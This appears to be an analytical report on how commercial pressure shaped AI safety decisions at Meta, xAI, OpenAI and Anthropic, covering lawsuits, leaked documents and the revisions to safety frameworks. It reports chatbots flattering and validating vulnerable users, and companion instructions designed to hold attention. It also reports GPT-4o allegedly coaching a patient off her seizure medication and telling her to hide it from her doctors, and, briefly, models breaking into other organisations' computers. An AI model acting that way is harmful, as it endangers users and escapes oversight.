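New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over child safety on its platforms. Internal documents from the case became public in January 2026, shortly before the trial. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), they show that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

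The documents also include objections from staff. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created underage romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block adults from creating them because "it sexualizes minors". The Western Journal, a conservative site that draws partly on The Guardian, quotes both, along with a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the summary, Zuckerberg thought the narrative should be framed around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

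In March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The message is second-hand, and managers sometimes cite the chief executive to end an argument. Still, it was written at the time and records that staff proposed a specific safeguard and leaders rejected it. Few of the OpenAI cases have a comparable record.

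Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of picking documents selectively. He said even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots be unavailable to younger users and that adults be unable to create underage characters for romance, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also reports that he opposed explicit conversations with minors. The position Stone describes is consistent with the leaked rule, which allowed romance with children but not sexual acts. But a year later the Journal found that adults could still have romantic role-play with characters who described themselves as high-school students, which conflicts with that position. Meta either did not carry out Zuckerberg's direction or later reversed it.

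Zuckerberg may have sincerely believed in choice, but that hardly explains why he would refuse parental controls, which would have given families another choice without restricting adults. A wish to keep teenagers using the product explains the refusal better. However, the controls would also have taken time to build, and a company in a hurry might have rejected them for that reason alone.

In March 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. It based the number of violations on how many under-18s had used Meta's platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, so readers can infer almost nothing about chatbots from the total. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, according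 to Fortune (2026).

Biedscheid's judgment, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), deals with chatbots only briefly. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended. He held that harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", which is a good answer to Meta's earlier claim that the Journal's tests were hypothetical. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18, and to stop adults from simulating such interactions with a minor.

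Biedscheid also found that Meta had designed features of Facebook and Instagram, such as notifications and infinite scroll, to maximise engagement, and that these features harmed teenagers. He did not find that Meta had loosened its chatbots' rules to gain users. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) point out in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Biedscheid's order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safeguards. Meta has said it will appeal.

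### Grok's companions and "user active seconds"

Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, as an edgy alternative to rivals that Musk considered "woke", but for a long time it ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps on Apple's store. After Musk left his US government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, pressing staff to make Grok more popular. Two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of The Washington Post that he championed a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Their article, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network that xAI had absorbed.

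Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a possessive anime girlfriend. It offered her to paying SuperGrok subscribers, according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the instructions for Ani from the source code of Grok's website. xAI had instructed her to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be extremely jealous. It instructed another companion to form a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now", and a third to revive a stalled conversation with a question or a story.

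These instructions are among the best evidence of motive in any of the cases because they explicitly direct xAI's character to hold the user's attention by emotional means. OpenAI, by contrast, may have produced a flattering model by accident when it rewarded answers that people liked. The instructions do not show who wrote them or whether Musk read them, but they are a written record rather than a disgruntled employee's recollection.

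Musk gave other reasons for the companions, saying they would strengthen people's real-world connections and, "counter-intuitively", raise the birth rate, as The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reported. He may believe this, since he often worries about population decline. But a character who becomes jealous when the user mentions other people seems unlikely to encourage him to meet them.

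The company also changed how it trained Grok. It had once told staff to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two people said that this policy had changed by summer 2025, and one employee was told that labelling AI-generated nudes was acceptable. Another said that the speech team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. xAI also released Grok 4 that year without a model card.

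### Eleven days of sexualised images

xAI had plenty of warning about its image tools. In August 2025, a "spicy" mode for making videos produced nude deepfakes, or realistic fake images, of the singer Taylor Swift without anyone asking for nudity, according to The Verge. An employee who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Safety teams at X repeatedly told management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact.

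In December 2025, xAI built its image editor into X and opened it to anyone with an account. People could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. X's existing filters caught abuse images mainly by comparing them with a database of known ones, so they were of little use against edited pictures, which were all new.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or more than 11,000 an hour, and that 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. Common Sense Media (2026), which assesses technology for families, reported nearly 6,700 requests an hour for suggestive or undressed images. The two figures measure different things, but each implies well over a million images or requests in 11 days. The New York Times (2026) found that the images Grok produced in just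 a few days outnumbered the collections on other deepfake websites.

Some later accounts claim more than the nonprofit estimated. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The nonprofit estimated the number of sexualised images that appeared to show children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which could be true even if the estimate is right, because sexualised images don't always show nudity.

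He also said that Grok would allow partial nudity of "imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. That is reasonable for fiction, but these pictures showed real women. Many of them had never used Grok, so xAI did not risk losing them as customers.

### Limits that followed the law

xAI tightened its rules in stages, and reporters or state investigators soon found gaps in the first two.

| Date | New limit | Reported gap |
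|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Only subscribers can generate and edit images | Subscribers could still make sexualised images of real people, Virginia alleges |
| Mid-January 2026 | No images of real people in revealing clothing where these are illegal | US users could still make them in the Grok app |
| By October 2026 | No pornography for UK users of the Grok app, and no sexually explicit talk from companions such as Ani | None reported yet |

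The first limit had a commercial advantage because people now had to pay to use the tool. It may also have deterred abuse, because subscribers are easier to identify. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that some such images were still online.

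Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. The European Commission, California's attorney general and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations, and Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported. Ofcom had also announced the new UK limits on Grok, as *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) describes.

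Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies set aside standard safety measures to attract millions of new users, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* quotes his complaint: "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The company replied that it had acted promptly once it learned of the misuse. That is hard to reconcile with the warnings that former employees describe, but those employees are unnamed, and Virginia will need the messages themselves as evidence.

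xAI puts the blame on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child abuse material, its first such suit, while facing others that blamed the company, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported. Both could be at fault. A man who asks for an illegal picture has done wrong, and so has a company that supplies it after its staff warned that people would ask.

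### Money or a dislike of rules

The four questions have different answers for Meta's chatbots, Grok's companions and Grok's image tools.

| Question | Meta's chatbots | Grok's companions | Grok's image tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there commercial pressure? | Yes, Zuckerberg feared missing another popular product | Yes, Musk tracked time spent chatting | Yes, Grok trailed its rivals |
| Did an identifiable decision follow? | Yes, the role-play exception and the refusal of parental controls | Yes, the instructions, but their author is unknown | Yes, opening the editor to all X users, but nobody has said who approved it |
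| Did safety get worse? | Probably | Unclear, as there was no earlier version | Almost certainly |
| Would the company have decided otherwise without the pressure? | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

Meta's chatbot misbehaved less than its rivals' in the 2023 contest, which provides a rough measure of its behavior before the change. By 2025, according to the Journal, Meta was alone among its main competitors in offering romantic role-play. This comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody has published how often either version broke the rules with minors.

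Musk's opposition to restrictions is a serious alternative to the commercial explanation for the image tools, since he might have made the same choices with no interest in revenue. He had marketed Grok from the beginning as less censored than other chatbots. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children and a target of the images, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he would message engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically provocative. She is in a custody dispute with him, but her description fits his public statements. He also said that Grok's operating principle was to obey each country's laws, and xAI restricted images of real people only where they were illegal.

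An owner motivated only by a dislike of censorship would have had less reason to measure active seconds or to write instructions for reviving a dull conversation. That motive explains why Ani is allowed to talk about sex, but not why she is required to demand adoration. The commercial explanation is therefore much stronger for the companions than for the images. The two motives also reinforced each other, since Grok's main selling point was that it was less restricted than ChatGPT.

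Principle explains less of Meta's behavior than of xAI's. Meta began with a cautious chatbot, and its chief executive was reportedly upset that the team was playing it too safe and said that he had missed earlier trends. The references to choice and non-censorship appear in a note about how to frame the narrative, which may describe his convictions or only the planned publicity. The evidence on motive is better overall for Meta than for xAI because it includes a named decision-maker, named objectors and a rejected safeguard, although no Meta document is as blunt as xAI's instructions for Ani.

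### What permissiveness earned

Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January 2026 than in the same period of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The app rose into Apple's top 10, and Musk celebrated on X while the scandal was at its height. But xAI was also promoting a new model, and worldwide news coverage publicised the app. Some people probably downloaded Grok out of curiosity and deleted it a week later. Sensor Tower's figure cannot show how much of the growth lasted, but comparing downloads in Malaysia and Indonesia after they lifted their bans with downloads in similar countries might.

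Even less is known about Meta's gains. Its chatbots were not yet hugely popular in April 2025, but people used its AI characters mainly for companionship, despite the product team's efforts to interest them in holiday planning and homework. Strict limits on romance would therefore have threatened the characters' most popular use. Meta's researchers later reported that most new versions of its characters increased engagement, but did not say how much of the increase came from romantic talk or from teenagers.

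The costs are also uncertain. Meta will owe $942 million in New Mexico if it loses its appeal, mostly for matters other than chatbots. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 proven violations would cost Musk's companies $25 million, plus any profits the court made them surrender. Biedscheid declined to ban infinite scroll, partly because restricting Meta alone would have hurt its ability to compete, but he did not raise that concern about keeping its chatbots from flirting with children.

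## What happened to GPT-4o after the rollback

OpenAI could easily withdraw the April 2025 update because so many customers disliked it. The earlier version of GPT-4o that it restored was harder to withdraw because many people loved it, although it allegedly caused serious harm to a minority of users. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, brought it back when subscribers protested, and did not retire it until February 2026.

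### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues how his team was trying to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Some colleagues afterwards told him stories about their own relatives and friends. On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the new default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to push back against delusional thinking.

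OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o completely. But some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and they protested so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Reports of psychotic episodes among ChatGPT users were already public, according to The Decoder, so OpenAI had reason to consider the risk. It may not have seen bringing the model back as a safety decision, since software companies often restore an old version when customers complain about a new one.

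Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers greatly reduced how many people used it. However, those willing to pay for an old model probably included many of the people most attached to it, who may also have been at the greatest risk.

By October, OpenAI's leaders knew of the harm. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestreamed question-and-answer session that month, and Sam Altman replied that some users loved the model but that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults. Altman made this decision despite acknowledging the harm, and he had an alternative, since OpenAI had already removed the model once. His motive is less certain. He may have wanted to keep subscribers, to respect adults' choices, or both.

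### The "Code Orange" memo

The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who had access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

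Turley's message is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, although it is known through reporting, not an admission. In it, he linked competition with dissatisfaction about the model that had replaced GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call that model "safer" when describing the message, but it is unclear whether Turley used the word.

A goal of 5% growth does not necessarily make a chatbot more dangerous. OpenAI could have reached it with faster answers or better search, and nobody has reported which changes the memo led to. That autumn, OpenAI let customers choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality, but a friendly chatbot can still tell a user that his neighbours are not spying on him. The risk is that a team measured by daily use will have trouble distinguishing warmth from flattery, because both may bring people back.

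### How many users were in trouble

OpenAI also published its first estimates of how many users might be in distress, based on a statistical sample of conversations that Heidecke's team analysed after GPT-5's release. The team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

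Such small percentages are hard to measure accurately. Suppose 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A method that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and 300 incorrectly. The measured rate would be 0.07%, close to the true 0.05%, but more than 40% of the flags would be false. OpenAI's actual error rates could be lower or higher.

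Like the earlier count of nearly 50 crises, the estimates can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. They also can't show whether GPT-5 was an improvement. For that, OpenAI would need a similar sample from before August, when nearly everyone was using GPT-4o.

Some mental health professionals thought OpenAI was understating the danger. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. This is consistent with the 0.07% figure because most people prone to delusions are not having a crisis in any given week. But it suggests that a change in the model's behaviour could affect far more people than the 560,000 who already showed signs.

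Outside tests are better evidence that GPT-5 was safer. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than only recommending a crisis line. The laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had earlier studied ChatGPT's heaviest users also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

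Vasan said GPT-5 could not recognise harmful patterns over a long conversation, and the MIT researchers found that it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These weaknesses matter for commercial incentives because the most frequent users would probably encounter them most often. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

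### Two reasons for retiring GPT-4o

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Its official reason was that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. The Wall Street Journal reported another reason, according to The Decoder's summary. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models.

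OpenAI's 0.1% figure is less informative than it looks, because the company had restricted GPT-4o to subscribers and made another model the default. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. The Decoder notes that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Both reasons may be true. If OpenAI thought the model was dangerous, falling use reduced the financial cost of acting on that belief. The Journal also reported that people at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. On this account, the company gave up one of its most successful models after it had lost most of its commercial value.

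The retirement also distressed some users, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that losing it could lead some users to suicide. Nobody has counted how many people the model helped or harmed. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model, but campaigners are likely to be much more attached than ordinary users.

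In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o's medical advice for her death. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died on or about 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed the model. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

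If OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o the previous August, Wan could not have followed its advice in January. GPT-5 might have given similar advice, though. Researchers could test this by sending her messages to both models many times and having neurologists judge the replies. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, noted that the model was no longer available, and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needed urgent attention.

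### The California cases

Families had begun suing OpenAI well before it retired GPT-4o. A motion to have one judge handle eight California cases together was filed on 14 November 2025. Five of the cases concerned deaths, including those of two teenagers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court held a hearing on 30 January 2026, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, and soon afterwards grouped 12 or 13 suits.

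By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a dispute about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family would have to show that ChatGPT was defective and caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would make the families' cases harder to win. The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects.

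One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT gave him dark philosophical ideas to deepen his engagement and continued the conversation after he said he was suicidal. The conversations took place after GPT-4o's retirement, so he was presumably using a newer model. If the allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger, although a single death cannot show whether such failures had become rarer.

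### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. The state claims that the company put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). It wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and a ruling that ChatGPT is a public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*).

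OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, from developing new models without independent approval, and from letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The last request most directly addresses the incentive in dispute, but it would be hard to enforce because a court would have to distinguish a useful follow-up question from one meant to keep somebody talking.

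OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. This addresses the fear of uncontrollable AI better than the complaint about prolonged conversations. The company had earlier denied responsibility for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which led the state to open a criminal investigation. It said ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people used for legitimate purposes.

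On 14 October, eight more states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of weakening safeguards to raise revenue. They want penalties, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from those it harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taking away those profits would directly weaken the incentive to weaken safeguards, but someone would have to calculate how much a harmed teenager had been worth to OpenAI. Many teenagers use ChatGPT without paying, so most of their value may lie in future subscriptions.

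At the announcement in Iowa, state attorney general Brenna Bird quoted Altman as saying "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", and said she and her colleagues refused to accept that (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Society also accepts some harm from cars and medicines. The case against OpenAI is stronger if it could have prevented the harm cheaply or if it misled users about the risk.

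Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Some of the allegations may concern events before OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states argue that adding safeguards doesn't prove ChatGPT is now safe enough.

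| Cases over harm to users | Filed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated private suits in California | From August 2025 | 33 suits before one judge on 1 December 2026, with the product question in dispute |
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | In state court, with the injunction request undecided in mid-November |
| Eight states | 14 October 2026 | No known ruling |
| Oregon | November 2026 | No known ruling |

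The position in Florida comes from Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No court is known to have found that ChatGPT caused any of the alleged injuries, so the pressure on OpenAI has come from the prospect of losing and publicity.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It was supposed to behave less like a friend, alert parents to dangerous conversations, and let them set study hours. In early October, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

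Testers linked about a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Other tests, on accounts with longer histories, produced four alerts. OpenAI said afterwards that alerts begin only three hours after parents link an account. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute replied that this applied to only some of its accounts, and that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the features were fully launched.

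In its replies to the teenagers themselves, ChatGPT also gave hotline numbers less often after the launch, which the delay doesn't explain. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of these cases before the launch and 23% afterwards, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. That fall, from about 66 replies to 46, is unlikely to be due to chance. References to a doctor or mental health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was replacing generic hotline messages with more specific advice.

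Some protections in ChatGPT for Teens worked. It refused explicit sexual role-play, and it recognised that a girl with an eating disorder was in physical danger and told her to speak to her mother and a doctor. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as a campaign by OpenAI's opponents. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, said the product had been "rushed to market", but he inferred this from its faults and cited no internal schedule.

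At about the same time, OpenAI published figures showing that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours in a row, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?*. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the lawsuits concern a small minority. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2% would be 200,000. OpenAI added that over 80% of sessions that long included at least one prompt about learning, but a teenager could ask one homework question and then confide in the chatbot for the rest of the session.

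### Did customers force the improvements?

Defenders of OpenAI can point out that it replaced its default model with a safer one less than four months after the April update, before any family had sued over a death. On this view, OpenAI fixed the product because bad publicity threatened its reputation, and the threat of lawsuits later strengthened that incentive.

Critics can point out that subscribers wanted GPT-4o, the riskier model, back and that OpenAI restored it for six months. The company's concern that GPT-5 was not connecting with users also suggests that switching to the safer model hurt its business.

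| Step | Date | Most likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | August 2025 | Publicity and OpenAI's safety staff |
| GPT-4o returned | August 2025 | Paying users |
| Parental controls | September 2025 | The Raine family's suit and publicity |
| Friendlier personality announced | October 2025 | Users and competition |
| GPT-4o retired | February 2026 | Reported worries about harm, low use and perhaps the lawsuits |
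| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Probably the lawsuits and state investigations, but also the wish to keep teenage users |

Most of these explanations are inferences from timing and reporting. They suggest that after April 2025, the customers who complained loudest about GPT-4o mostly wanted to keep it, while much of the pressure for safety came from OpenAI's own staff, journalists and victims' families. Reputation seems to have mattered, as Klein and Leffler would expect, but not mainly because customers rejected the model.

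Lawsuits could change such a decision. Suppose keeping an old model for six months retains 200,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $24 million in total. The company expects the model to contribute to ten serious injuries, and a successful claim to cost $5 million. If each injury has a 30% chance of leading to a successful claim, the expected cost is $15 million, and a company that cares only about money keeps the model. If the chance is 60%, the expected cost is $30 million, and it retires the model. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service therefore matters beyond the current cases, because successful claims would probably be less likely if courts accepted it.

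### What retention data would show

OpenAI could test both readings with its records of who kept using ChatGPT. The most useful would compare people randomly given GPT-4o or GPT-5 before the August launch, with separate results for users who were strongly attached to the chatbot. Suppose that 1% of users were strongly attached, and the figures for those still using ChatGPT a month later were as follows:

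| Users | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly attached | 95% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 60% |
| All users | 60.35% | 60.1% |

In this case, the safer model would have cost OpenAI almost nothing overall, and the protests would have come from a small group. Commercial pressure would not explain well why OpenAI kept GPT-4o, unless the attached users were unusually likely to pay. But if the figure for everyone else had fallen from 60% to 57%, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to make GPT-5 more like GPT-4o.

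Cancellation data would also help. If cancellations jumped after 7 August and the jump ended when GPT-4o returned, its size would show how much revenue OpenAI protected by restoring the model. After retiring GPT-4o in February, OpenAI could see how many of the model's remaining users stayed, but it would need a survey to learn whether the others had moved to a less careful chatbot.

These comparisons would still not separate the effect of warmth from that of validation, because GPT-5 was both colder and less validating than GPT-4o. OpenAI could separate the two by randomly assigning users to four versions of one model, each either warm or cool and trained either to challenge false beliefs or to go along with them. If people returned to the warm version that challenged false beliefs as often as to the warm version that went along with them, OpenAI could pursue its 5% goal without bringing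 back what made GPT-4o dangerous.

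## Pledges and pauses when competitors are close

Safety measures put a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals skip them. A developer that delays a model for a month may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and the public may end up using the competitor's model anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited this problem when they revised their safety pledges. But in 2026 both companies stopped some of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October.

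### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The new version has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promised not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development.

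The most disputed clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

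The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival has none is sound for some dangers but not for others. Suppose that 100 criminals want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 100 can use that one, and OpenAI's restrictions protect hardly anyone. But if models can cause a disaster without any criminal's help, a second careless developer adds a second source of accidents. Suppose the rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If OpenAI relaxes its precautions and its own model's chance rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 6% to almost 10%.

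OpenAI's first condition should rule out the second case, but the company makes that assessment itself, and its leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is also weak if the rival has almost none. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it did not meet the new criteria, which include harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The timing looks convenient, because persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o above low. But that rating had not stopped GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI gave no competitive reason for the change.

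Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update either. The framework covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in ability, and that update mainly changed the model's manner. OpenAI has since included "harmful manipulation" in a separate framework that it wrote to address new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

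Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and to pause if a model was about to reach a more dangerous level of ability before the safeguards for that level were ready.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its remaining promises to delay a highly capable model depend on its competitors.

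| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
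| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, which are Anthropic's scenarios, though Anthropic does not state it. Commercial pressure is greatest in this case. In the race model described earlier, a leader cuts its precautions as its lead shrinks, and Anthropic's promise to delay lapses at about the same point.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

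Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. It wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, it could not call them safe, but those results did not prove them dangerous. By the time a laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

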